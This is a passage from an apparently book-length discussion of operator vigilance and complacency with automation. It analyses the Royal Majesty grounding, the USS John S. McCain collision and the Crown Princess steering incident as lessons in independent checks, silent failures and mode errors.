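The last column shows why this calculation is hard to use at work. Operators don't know the real failure rate, so they act on a belief about it. About four in ten operators of the least reliable machine would get through a year without a failure, and their year would look just like a year with the most reliable one. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000 hours, someone would need about 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly 17 years of one person's work. Managers who pool the records of many identical machines can collect those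 hours much sooner, but they then have to pass the figure on to the operators.

People can assume something is safe after it has gone well only once. *Complacency* describes a near miss with a train at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. The track workers had walked back from the site earlier that day with trains running and without incident, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch.

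Missed failures can also distort an operator's belief about how often a machine fails. Gawron describes the vicious circle hypothesis of vigilance, in which observers who miss signals conclude that signals are rarer than they are, require stronger evidence before reporting one, and so miss more. The same could happen with machines whose failures are discovered elsewhere, such as a defect that only the customer finds. If the machine fails once in 2,000 hours and the operator notices one failure in five, they will see one failure in 10,000 hours on average, which is the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile.

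The objection therefore narrows the charge of complacency without removing it. Under the definition, it is complacent to stop checking a machine that fails once in 2,000 hours but not one that fails once in 50,000, even if the operators of both miss a failure on the same night. But the participants in the 1992 report were probably not making a sound calculation, since those whose computer failed more than three times as often did not catch a larger share of its failures. The constant group also did no better at the joystick or fuel tasks, so its weaker monitoring brought no measurable benefit.

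The calculation also assumes that the operator who spends the minute checking would bear the whole loss of 10,000. In practice, most of that loss may fall on the firm, the passengers or the neighbours, so an operator can check too little for everyone else's good and still be acting sensibly from their own point of view.

### Remedies and their limits

Mackworth found that people detected more when he shortened their watches, gave them breaks or told them how they were doing. Shorter watches are the most direct answer to the vigilance decrement, but they would have to be very short, because half the decline in detection comes within 15 minutes. They also mean more handovers. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process is doing, so preparing for a half-hour watch could take as long as the watch itself. There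 is also little reason to expect short watches to cure complacency, which appeared after about 20 minutes in an experiment with 30-minute sessions. Adding a second watcher may not solve the problem either. Gawron cites Earl Wiener's finding that in some midair collisions both the pilot and the air traffic controller had failed to notice the danger.

Another approach is to give people periods of manual work, so that they have a reason to look. In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch describes, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. One likely reason is that a person at the controls can feel a change in how the system responds. But Bainbridge warns that manual operators may be just as poor as monitors at noticing changes in variables they don't use for control. She suggested letting operators take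 hands-on control for a short period in each shift.

The complacency researchers tried short alternations in a separate study of another 24 young adults. Eighteen of them did ten minutes by hand, ten with one of the three tasks automated, and ten by hand again, four times over. The other six had no automation, for comparison. With one task automated, people did better at some of the others, though the gain faded with practice, and they showed no lasting loss when they went back to manual control. But the researchers had built small deviations into the automation, and participants reported only 50 per cent of them for the joystick task, 40 per cent for the gauges and 25 per cent for the fuel. These figures may understate what people can notice, because the researchers did not ask after every block, to keep people from hunting for deviations. They are still low for people who had done the same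 task by hand minutes earlier.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also lists an effect of intermittently returning control to the operator among its benchmark findings. Manual spells therefore have laboratory support, but the better the machine is than a person at the job, the more each spell worsens the output. Where only the machine is fast enough, manual spells are possible only in a simulator.

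The most disputed remedy is to insert test failures so that the monitor has something to find. Bainbridge called it a mistake to increase the rate of computer failures artificially, because the operator would stop trusting the system. Gawron compares inserting false signals to crying wolf, and cites an experiment by Thackray and colleagues in which irrelevant signals greatly slowed people's response to real ones. However, Mitta and Folds found that operators of a system for detecting traffic incidents performed better when it had high rates of both false and correct alarms. Warm, Dember and Hancock concluded from a number of experiments that watching is demanding and frustrating work. If they are right, inserting signals gives tired people more to do, which weakens the argument that it helps by stimulating bored observers.

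Tests could mislead operators. With one real failure in 2,000 hours and a test every 20 hours, an operator sees 100 tests for every real failure. Anyone who notices something odd can therefore be about 99 per cent sure that it is a test, and may treat it as one.

Tests have an advantage over the other remedies because the organisers know exactly what the operator should have found, so they can give accurate results. This is otherwise difficult in real work, since nobody can count failures that everyone missed. A firm could avoid deceiving operators about the machine by announcing that it runs tests, saying how often, and reporting the real failure rate separately. Retraining after a missed test would give operators a personal reason to check, even when real failures are too rare to justify it. If the retraining took 30 minutes, an hourly check would save the operator 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 minutes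 on average, more than the minute it takes. Field trials would have to show whether this works for years in a real control room, because operators might learn to recognise the tests.

Checking more often helps only if the checks can reveal the fault. The 5 minutes in the calculation above applies only if every check catches the failure. If a check catches one failure in ten, it prevents an average loss of half a minute and isn't worth making. If it uses the same faulty data as the machine, as on the *Royal Majesty*, it prevents no loss.

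## Checks that share the fault they should catch: the grounding of the Royal Majesty

At 10.25 p.m. on 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a sandbank about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The night was clear, and the officers thought they were in a shipping lane 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, and five tugs pulled the ship free the next evening, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The NTSB found that every navigation instrument on board was working except for one antenna cable. The officers had several ways of checking the ship's position, but none of them revealed an error that grew for more than 33 hours.

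### A loose cable

The bridge took the ship's position from a GPS (satellite positioning) receiver. The receiver's antenna stood on the roof of the bridge, and its cable lay unsecured where people sometimes walked. The cable had been painted over at least twice. At 12.52 p.m. on 9 June, about 52 minutes after the ship was due to leave Bermuda, the cable separated from the antenna enough to cut off the satellite signals. They came back briefly, then stopped for good just before 1.12. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, a paper that retells the accident from the crew's point of view, suggest that somebody lowering the flags after departure may have stumbled over the cable, but the investigators never established the cause.

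When it lost the satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning from its last good position, using the gyrocompass and the speed log. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was complete, when receivers needed a way to handle gaps in coverage. Four things indicated that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning.

| Sign that the receiver had lost the satellites | Why it had no effect |
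|---|---|
| Chirps like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all | The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and probably nobody heard it |
| The codes SOL (no satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning), on the display for the rest of the voyage | The officers read the position and missed the codes |
| A flag in the data to the autopilot, which changed from "valid" to "invalid" | The autopilot's software didn't read the flag |
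| A switch inside the receiver, which closed so that it could set off an outside alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm to it |

The autopilot missed the flag because two manufacturers had read the same data standard differently. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the National Marine Electronics Association (NMEA), which publishes the standard, explains how. Each message carried a label for the kind of instrument that sent it, but there was no agreed way to indicate that a GPS receiver was dead reckoning. Raytheon therefore kept the GPS label on all its positions and relied on the flag to mark the bad ones.

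STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that anything with a GPS label came from satellites. It expected a failed receiver to send blanks, stop sending, or repeat the same position, all of which the autopilot could detect. The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* instead sent false positions that moved at the ship's speed. STN Atlas said it had heard during construction that another receiver would back up the GPS, but not that the GPS receiver would fall back on dead reckoning. The NTSB still thought the company should have programmed the autopilot to read the flag, because the company claimed to comply with the standard that included the flag.

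The autopilot worked as designed, steering to keep the reported position on the programmed track. Because the reported position never showed any drift, the autopilot made no correction for it. The wind was about 16 knots from the east-north-east. The NTSB estimated that such a wind could set up a current of 0.32 knots, which would carry a ship about 11 miles in 33 hours. The wind on the ship's tall sides would have pushed it further. Over roughly 600 miles, an error of 17 miles is an angle of only about 1.6 degrees, and the heading and speed on the bridge looked normal throughout.

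### Why the safeguards stayed silent

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It kept a dead-reckoning estimate of its own, compared this with the position from the GPS receiver, and sounded loudly if they differed by more than a limit, which was 200 metres on this voyage. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same gyrocompass and speed log, and neither allowed for wind or current:

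GPS receiver's estimate − autopilot's estimate = (true position − drift) − (true position − drift) = 0

The drift cancels out, so the alarm would not have sounded however far the ship went off course. The autopilot also restarted its own estimate from each GPS position it accepted. This made the alarm good at catching sudden jumps, the form GPS trouble had taken before, but poor at catching errors that built up slowly.

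A separate alarm was designed to sound if the ship strayed too far from its programmed track. It measured the distance between the track and the GPS position. The autopilot was steering to keep that same GPS position on the track, so the alarm had no deviation to detect.

The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, on the master's orders, and a company circular called for checking the position at least every half hour. Neither instruction specified a source for the position, and the officers copied the latitude and longitude from the GPS display. The plots could only repeat the receiver's error, however carefully the officers read the numbers, so Bainbridge's worry about inattentive log-keepers hardly applied. To catch the error, an officer had to notice the two codes beside the numbers or get the position from another source.

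The depth alarm used a separate instrument, an echo sounder that measured the water under the keel. The officers testified that they normally set it to sound at less than 3 metres. In harbour they set it to 0 because it would otherwise have gone off continually. Investigators found it still at 0 after the accident. The ship crossed several shallow patches on the way, and the NTSB concluded that the usual setting would have alerted the second officer on watch perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have pressed a button to see the depth on the console. A depth alarm could only have helped near the end of the voyage, since a ship in deep ocean can be miles off course with plenty of water under it.

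The best check was the Loran-C receiver beside the GPS receiver. It worked out the position from radio stations on land, and it showed the right position when the ship grounded. The navigator had compared the two at about 12.30 on the first day and found their positions within a mile of each other. That was a sound check, but he made it 22 minutes before the first loss of the GPS signal.

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions again at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found the Loran-C position about a mile to the south-east. This is hard to believe, because the ship was drifting off course by about half a mile an hour, and Degani's partly dramatised book chapter, *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, puts the error at 14 miles by 5 p.m. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking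 the two systems.

The autopilot received data from both receivers but used only the one the crew had selected, and it could not compare them. If it had been able to compare them and sound an alarm at a difference of 2 miles, the alarm would have sounded after 1 to 3 miles of drift, allowing for a Loran-C error of up to a mile in either direction. That would have been two to six hours after the cable parted, on the first evening, with more than a day's sailing still to go.

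### The buoys and the lookouts

Ships approaching Boston from the south enter a pair of traffic lanes that keep them clear of the shoals around Nantucket. A line of buoys marks the lanes. The first buoy is called BA and the next BB. The master phoned the bridge at 4.45 p.m. on 10 June to ask when the chief officer expected to see BA, and was told it was about two and a half hours away.

At 6.45 the chief officer saw a radar echo seven miles ahead to the left. It appeared when and where he expected BA, and it lay exactly on the mark for BA on the radar map, a drawing of the route and its buoys laid over the radar picture. The system placed this drawing using the GPS position, so every mark on it was about 15 miles off. The echo probably came from the Asia Rip buoy, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-south-west of BA. By then the ship had drifted about the same distance in about the same direction,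 so this buoy's echo fell on the mark for BA.

The ship passed the buoy at a distance of a mile and a half at 7.20, but the glare of the setting sun kept the chief officer from seeing it. When the master phoned ten minutes later, the chief officer told him they had passed BA and that he had picked it up on radar. The master did not ask whether anyone had seen it, and the chief officer did not mention that he hadn't. He also didn't tell the second officer this when he handed over to him at 8 p.m.

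The second officer reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At about 8.30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers at the eastern end of Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from them. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more. The master came to the bridge shortly afterwards, and nobody told him about the lights.

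The crews of two fishing boats had also noticed the ship and watched it on their own radar. At 8.42 one boat called it by radio in English, and between calls the crews talked to each other in Portuguese. "He is very wrong," one said. They gave the ship's correct position over the radio, but the bridge did not answer.

The second officer never saw the BB buoy, either by eye or on radar. He told the master that he had, first when the master phoned at 9.45 to ask about it and again when the master came up at about 10. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master left at about 10.10. A few minutes later a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again took no action.

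At 10.20 the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered the wheel hard to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### Tracing a check back to its source

An independent check does not use the same data or instruments as the thing it checks. On the *Royal Majesty*, the position alarm was not independent, though its name suggests it was. The lookouts were independent but had no automatic connection to any system.

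A designer can trace a check by writing down the two things it compares, following each back to the instrument or person that supplied it, and looking for anything both depend on. The designer then has to repeat this for each way the equipment can fail, because sources that are normally independent can stop being so when something breaks.

| Check on the GPS position | Independent while the satellites worked? | Independent after the cable parted? |
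|---|---|---|
| Position alarm | Yes: satellites against gyrocompass and speed log | No: gyrocompass and speed log on both sides |
| Off-track alarm | No | No |
| Hourly plot | No | No |
| Radar echo matched to the radar map | Partly: the echo was independent, but the map's marks came from the GPS position | Partly, in the same way |
| Depth alarm | Yes | Yes, but it was off in effect |
| Loran-C receiver | Yes | Yes, but nobody compared it properly |
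| Lookouts | Yes | Yes, but the officer did not act |

The position alarm stopped being an independent check just when the crew needed it. Someone who had traced how it worked only in normal operation would have approved it.

People can pass on a shared fault as well. The master said he had not checked the GPS or the Loran-C himself on his last visit because his officers had reported both buoys and the radar map showed the ship on its track. The reports and the map agreed, but both depended on the same GPS receiver. The chief officer had identified BA by its place on a map that the GPS had positioned, and the second officer had reported BB because the GPS showed the ship to be where BB should have been. The master could have found this out by asking how each officer had identified his buoy.

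Investigators can do the same tracing after an accident. Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003), in *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, listed the facts in the NTSB's account and linked two facts wherever the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. The graph runs from the shared gyrocompass and speed input, through two dead-reckoning estimates that agreed, to the alarm that did not sound. Listing the facts took the team about 12 person-hours, and drawing the graph took another 21. That is little work compared with the $7 million cost of the grounding, but the team already knew which failure to look for.

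Before an accident, engineers can use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they assume that each part fails in turn and work out what the rest of the system will do. The NTSB concluded that this analysis would probably have exposed the weaknesses on the *Royal Majesty*. When investigators broke the antenna connection on a test bench, the receiver switched to dead reckoning within two or three seconds and kept sending positions that moved. A technician could have found the same thing during the ship's sea trials by unplugging the antenna and waiting for an alarm.

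### Failing obviously

A silent failure leaves a machine's output looking normal to the people who use it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead. She noted that lists of human and machine abilities often give "graceful degradation", the ability to carry on somewhat less well when something goes wrong, as an advantage of people. She did not want designers to copy it in computers, because a machine that gets gradually worse is hard to monitor.

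After the GPS receiver lost its signal, its positions were nearly right for the first hour and slightly worse in each hour after that. A cruder receiver would have been safer because it would have set off the autopilot's position alarm. When investigators disconnected the heading and speed inputs as well as the antenna, the receiver kept sending its last position unchanged. At 19 knots, the *Royal Majesty* would have moved 200 metres from that position in about 20 seconds, enough to trigger the alarm. The ship ran aground partly because the receiver coped with lost signals better than the autopilot's designers expected.

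Obvious failures can cause problems too. The receiver had often lost its signals for a few minutes at a time, when tall buildings in port or the ship's own upper decks blocked the satellites. The radar map then jumped about the screen, which the crew called "chopping", and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers learned to change the autopilot's setting before they acknowledged the alarm, which kept the map steady until the signals returned. The company moved the antenna in February 1995, which largely fixed the problem. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the officers had come to think of GPS as unreliable only during chopping. They had learned to take a steady map as a sign that all was well, and the map stayed steady on this voyage.

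A better design would keep the dead reckoning, which is useful for a few minutes, and make the switch to it impossible to miss. The NTSB wanted an alarm that continues until somebody silences it. That alarm would also have interrupted the officers during earlier chopping, and people who are interrupted often learn to silence an alarm without reading it. Sounding it only after the signal has been lost for, say, ten minutes could limit this. The ship would have drifted less than 200 metres in that time.

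A crew can also miss a failure that is obvious on an instrument nobody checks. A logging printer at the back of the bridge got its course and speed from the GPS receiver. From the time the cable parted, it recorded courses alternating between 197° and 0° and a constant speed of 12.7 knots, while the ship was steering about 336° and, for most of the first day, going much faster. Anyone who compared the printout with the compass would have known something was wrong. But the printer was there to keep a record, and nobody seems to have used it to check anything.

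### Overreliance, or a reasonable mistake

The NTSB named four probable causes: the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them to use it, faults in the design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The board judged that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

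Lützhöft and Dekker object that this describes what the officers should have done without explaining what they did. They accuse the NTSB of citing research on how automation shapes people's behaviour and then falling back on the idea that these officers hadn't tried hard enough. They start from local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense given their knowledge, their goals and the limits on their time and attention.

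They also distinguish data that was available from data that people could actually observe. The GPS display showed the two codes throughout, but they were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. An officer who went there for a position to plot found one in the usual size and style, so he had no reason to look for anything else.

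This explains the missed codes better than overreliance does. All three watch officers and the master missed them for hours, though they had seen the codes before and knew what they meant. When four people of different ages and experience make the same mistake, the cause probably lies in something they shared, such as the display or the routine. The NTSB partly agreed. It criticised the small characters and the distance from the console, and suggested that after more than three years of reliable service the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed a second source. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in a system that ran faultlessly.

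The officers' neglect of Loran-C is partly understandable. Lützhöft and Dekker observe that the rule about cross-checking appeared in the international training convention and the autopilot's manual but not in the master's bridge guide or the company circular, and that the second officer had seen the whole crew rely on GPS. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had been taking watches alone for less than three weeks. They also argue that comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes real mental effort, which is true when the difference is a mile or two. But 17 miles west at that latitude is more than 20 minutes of longitude, which anyone who read one display after the other should have noticed. The officers therefore probably weren't making the comparison at all, as the NTSB found.

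The chief officer's mistake over the BA buoy is easy to understand, since an echo had appeared at the expected time and place. Lützhöft and Dekker think he probably believed that he had checked his position in two independent ways, by the radar map and by the buoy. His failure to say that he hadn't seen the buoy is harder to excuse, because it kept the master and the second officer from judging how good the identification was.

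Local rationality works least well for the second officer's last two hours, though Lützhöft and Dekker offer a reason for each thing he did. Reducing the radar range is normal practice near shore. He may have felt that the lookouts reported everything. The radio calls did not name his ship and gave a position far from where he thought he was, and the NTSB also thought it reasonable that he didn't answer. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that he thought of BB as a position in the lane, so by saying he had seen it he may have meant roughly that the ship had passed that position.

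The master, however, had twice asked the second officer whether he had seen the buoy. The bridge guide on the wall told officers to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark when they expected it, or sighted one unexpectedly. By 10.10 the second officer had not sighted the buoy and had no explanation for the red lights. He then received a report of broken water dead ahead. Looking at the Loran-C display would have taken him a few seconds. Lützhöft and Dekker write that "there were no warnings", meaning that he did not experience any of these events as a warning. That may accurately describe his state of mind, but it does not explain why he told the master he had seen the buoy when he knew he had not.

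Neither account rests on a full record of what the officers were thinking. The ship grounded in international waters, so the NTSB could take part only as a party to the US Coast Guard's inquiry and had no power to question witnesses or demand records itself. Lützhöft and Dekker relied mainly on the NTSB's account. Their suggestion that something "may have" distracted the second officer is a plausible story, and so is the NTSB's claim that he failed to act because of a bias towards the map display.

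The two explanations point to different remedies. If the officers relied too much on a good system, the cruise line should train and supervise them better. If they acted sensibly on what they could see, designers should change what officers see. Lützhöft and Dekker want displays that draw attention to changes, help people anticipate what will happen next, and let them spot a problem without doing sums. On the *Royal Majesty*, such a display might have drawn a circle around the ship's position that widened for as long as the receiver was dead reckoning. If its radius grew by half a mile an hour, it would have reached 12 miles after a day, and an officer could hardly have mistaken that for a good position.

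### The recommendations and the standards

The NTSB recommended both kinds of remedy. Of the 28 new recommendations it made in April 1997, roughly 18 concern equipment, its installation or technical standards, and eight concern officers' training and watchkeeping. It asked the cruise line to give its officers formal training on the automated bridge, training that STN Atlas had offered at extra cost and the line had not bought. It also asked that officers use more than one source for the ship's position. It asked STN Atlas to build bridge systems that compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagree, and Raytheon to build alarms that sound until somebody acts. It asked NMEA to add an explicit way for a receiver to report that it was dead reckoning.

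In August 1995, two months after the grounding, the NTSB issued five urgent recommendations asking the Coast Guard, manufacturers and shipowners' associations to warn their members and check for similar faults. By May 1996 it had closed all five as acceptably handled. This shows that the warnings went out, but not how many ships were inspected or changed. STN Atlas also took steps to update its software to a newer version of the data standard and to prevent receivers capable of dead reckoning from being used with its systems.

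Common standards for the whole bridge took longer. A working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, announced in 1990 that it planned to draft one. It submitted the draft to the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, in July 1996, a year after the grounding. When the NTSB published its findings in April 1997, it expected the standard to take effect by about 1999. In the meantime, the societies that certify ships for insurance had their own rules for automated bridges, but shipowners did not have to follow them.

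Manufacturers told an NTSB forum in March 1996 that they sometimes had trouble matching equipment from different firms, and that owners might replace parts of a bridge during a ship's life. They wanted an independent authority to make sure the whole system still worked together. The NTSB agreed and asked the Coast Guard to propose that such an authority inspect every automated bridge at installation and periodically afterwards.

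## Who has control: modes and handovers on the bridge

The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* switched from satellite positioning to dead reckoning without the officers noticing. Both were modes, settings that determine what a machine does with a given input or command. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the one the machine is in.

The cruise ship *Crown Princess*, which entered service in 2006, had a later model of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot. The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) describes three steering modes. Heading mode held a heading, course mode kept the ship moving in a chosen direction over the ground, and a third mode followed a programmed track. If an officer enters 040° while a one-knot current runs across the ship's path, the ship stays on its line in course mode but is a mile off it after an hour in heading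 mode.

Changing modes can also start an unintended manoeuvre. On another cruise ship in 1994, a second officer switched the autopilot from heading mode to track mode without knowing that the ship first had to be within 5° of the new course. It was 24° away, so it turned sharply and 13 people suffered minor injuries.

Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a US Navy bulletin, describes two mode errors that did no damage. At a change of watch on one ship, the new helmsmen assumed the autopilot was on, but the ship was in hand steering. It strayed about 40 degrees off course, towards a tug with a tow, before the navigator noticed. On another ship, the helmsman lost control of the rudders while leaving harbour, and a sailor at the back-up steering position in the stern used the switches there to take over. But control had been at the stern since a test the day before, so using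 the switches moved it to the bridge instead. The crew took up to 20 minutes to find the mistake.

A handover passes control from one person, station or machine to another. A takeover from a machine is a handover that often comes without warning. On a bridge, a handover can transfer the conn, which is the authority to order the ship's course and speed, or it can move control of the rudders or engines from one console to another. Either can happen without the other, so the officer giving the orders may not know which console controls the rudders or engines.

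### Splitting the helm in the Singapore Strait

Shortly after 5 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the chemical tanker *Alnic MC* in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait. More than 83,700 vessels of over 300 gross tons had passed through the strait the year before, or about 230 a day, according to the NTSB's investigation report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019).

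The helmsman was controlling both the rudders and the throttles. At 5.19 the captain saw that he was having trouble doing both while using 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to hold the ship against the current, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The captain ordered the team to split the job, with the helmsman keeping the steering and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, taking the throttles at a neighbouring touch-screen console.

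While the crew was transferring control of the throttles to another station, somebody transferred the steering as well. The Diplomat (2017), describing the Navy's inquiry, reports that the helmsman did this by accident. The NTSB later concluded that the transfer probably came from the lee helmsman's station. Soule's blog post *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, which goes through the NTSB's analysis, reports that both the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate, a more senior sailor on the watch, said they were transferring only the throttles. It remains unclear who transferred the steering.

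In the steering system's computer-assisted modes, people at both stations had to act to transfer control from one to the other. Backup manual mode removed this requirement, so any station could take control on its own. The Navy's written guidance gave a computer-assisted mode as the normal one, but the *McCain* usually ran in backup manual. The captain told investigators that backup manual gave a "more direct form of communication" between the steering and the console, and that captains of other ships also preferred it. Wanting less software between the wheel and the rudders is reasonable, but the mode also removed a safeguard, and the crew would notice its absence only when somebody made a mistake.

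The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. Nobody was applying the right rudder that had held the ship on course, so the ship began to turn slowly to port (left), towards the tanker's path. The captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The transfer had also separated the two throttles, which normally moved together, and the lee helmsman pulled back only the port one. The starboard propeller was then turning faster than the port one, which tightened the turn.

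### Three minutes without steering

For roughly the next three minutes, the crew believed they had lost steering, although it was available throughout. Several people acted on mistaken beliefs about the controls.

| Who | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Lee helmsman and boatswain's mate | They were moving only the throttles | The steering moved too |
| Helmsman | The steering had failed | The lee helmsman's console had it |
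| Helmsman | The emergency override button would send control to the stern | It would have given the bridge its steering back |
| Officer of the deck, who directed the watch | The system was already in backup manual mode, so the team could skip the override | It was no longer in that mode |
| Lee helmsman | He was slowing the ship | He was slowing one propeller |

The officer of the deck made a mode error. The emergency procedure for a loss of steering began with pressing the override button, and skipping that step would have been reasonable if the system had still been in backup manual mode. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing the button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision.

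When the helmsman went on to the next step of the procedure, control passed to the steering station at the stern. The sailor there did not know that the station's rudder setting was already at 33 degrees left, and the rudders swung hard to port. Nobody thought to take control back at the wheel. According to The Diplomat, steering moved between the wheel, the touch screen and the stern five times in two minutes.

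The throttles stayed mismatched for more than a minute. Investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read the propeller speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge, so the crew could probably have seen the mismatch if they had looked. Nobody was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. The crew also did not give other ships the radio warning that the captain's standing orders required, and the *Alnic MC*'s master at first expected the destroyer to pass ahead of him, according to Professional Mariner.

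The ships collided at 5.24, about five minutes after the order to split the work. The tanker's bow struck a compartment where 12 sailors were sleeping, which flooded in less than a minute. Ten of them died. The collision injured another 48 people on the destroyer. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the NTSB concluded that the crew could still have avoided the tanker 30 seconds before it hit.

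The crew looked for a breakdown when they needed to find out which console had the steering. The Navy's bulletin on near misses suggests that other crews could make the same mistake, since none of its four cases involved a failure of the steering equipment. But the Navy chose those four as lessons, so they don't show how often an apparent loss of steering is real.

### Oversight, training and the touch screen

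The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It named three contributing factors: the bridge team lost track of what was happening around the ship, the team failed to follow the emergency procedures, and the steering was in backup manual mode. Outside its statement of probable cause, the NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

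The US Navy found that nobody on the *McCain*'s bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console during a loss of steering. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from a cruiser with a different console, and the captain had signed the boatswain's mate's qualification on the day he arrived. The ship's helm qualification did not require sailors to show that they could transfer control between stations. The 14 people on the bridge had also averaged only about five hours' rest in the previous 24, and the NTSB judged the lee helmsman especially tired.

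The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move the steering between bridge stations either. The manuals did not explain how to link the throttles or warn that some actions unlinked them automatically. The Navy's investigators concluded that nobody had clearly told the crews of ships with this system about its "known vulnerabilities", according to a ProPublica investigation republished by gCaptain.

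The NTSB's narrower criticism of the screen itself was that moving the throttle for each propeller shaft separately was "unnecessarily complex" (quoted in Schogol, 2019, *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*). The lee helmsman also could not feel through the screen when the two throttles moved apart. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the consoles and software varied from ship to ship, so even good training on one destroyer might not have prepared a sailor for another.

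These explanations support each other, because a console that is hard to use requires more training, and the Navy provided little. gCaptain points out that the system had run for years without a major incident. That suggests crews could manage it on an ordinary day, but it's weak evidence that they could safely transfer control in heavy traffic with borrowed sailors. The public record is also incomplete, because the Navy had parts redacted from the NTSB's full report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

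Only one of the NTSB's seven recommendations addresses the design of the controls, asking the Navy to follow an international standard when it modernises them. The others concern radio use, written procedures, manuals, training, rest, and guidance to use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. The last most directly addresses the accidental transfer. But the Navy's written guidance had already called a computer-assisted mode normal, and captains ignored it because they preferred backup manual. Repeating the guidance will achieve little unless somebody checks which mode ships are using or designers make backup manual harder to select.

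### Back to levers

In August 2019 the Navy announced it would go back to physical throttles on destroyers that had touch-screen ones. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran its shipbuilding programmes, said the controls had become "overly complex" and that shipbuilders had a lot of say in bridge design because no Navy specification covered it. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the most common request in surveys of the fleet was for throttles that sailors could use.

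The levers work alongside the touch screen. A sailor can lock them together, and anyone on the bridge can see when the levers are apart. This is a good solution to the mismatched throttles, but it would not have prevented the accidental transfer of steering, which came earlier and started the turn. The surveys show that sailors prefer levers, but they don't show whether sailors make fewer mistakes with them.

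The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020, on the destroyer *Ramage*. Progress since then has been slow. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that sailors from two more destroyers, the *Mitscher* and the *Mahan*, trained on the levers and new software at a Navy site in Philadelphia in November 2022. Sailors from the *Fitzgerald*, which had its own fatal collision in 2017, trained there in May 2023. Their ship was due to get the new system the following year, according to a second notice by Sullivan. Neither notice gives the number of ships converted.

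Until the work is complete, some destroyers of the same class will have levers and others won't, so sailors who move between ships will have one more difference to deal with. The Navy had already counted more than 20 kinds of ship control console in the fleet, according to its bulletin. Officials told USNI News that they wanted controls to match within each class of ship, down to where the heading appears on a screen, but were not trying to match them across the whole fleet.

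### Taking over and making it worse

The officer at the wheel of the *Crown Princess* had control of the rudders and knew it. The ship left Port Canaveral, Florida, on the afternoon of 18 July 2006 with 4,545 people on board, about a month after it entered service. At 3.01 p.m. the crew engaged the autopilot in heading mode, and within minutes the ship began to swing from side to side. "We're wandering all over the place," the captain said.

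The ship was doing about 19 knots with roughly 5 metres of water under its keel. High speed in shallow water makes steering less predictable, and the autopilot was set for deep water. Although the sea was calm, the crew also had it on a setting for rough seas, which let the heading wander more. When an alarm warned that the autopilot had reached its limit of 5 degrees of rudder, the staff captain, second in command, raised the limit to 10. He told investigators that the limit made no real difference in heading mode, but the NTSB concluded that raising it allowed wider swings.

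After the accident, the manufacturer added two alarms based on depth and speed. The first sounds when the depth *d*, in metres, is less than 0.085*v*², where *v* is the speed in knots, and the second when it is less than 0.065*v*². At 20 knots these limits are 34 and 26 metres. The *Crown Princess* was in about 17 metres of water when the second officer took the wheel, and would have had to slow to about 16 knots to avoid the second alarm. The alarms would have warned the captain at least ten minutes before he handed over the conn.

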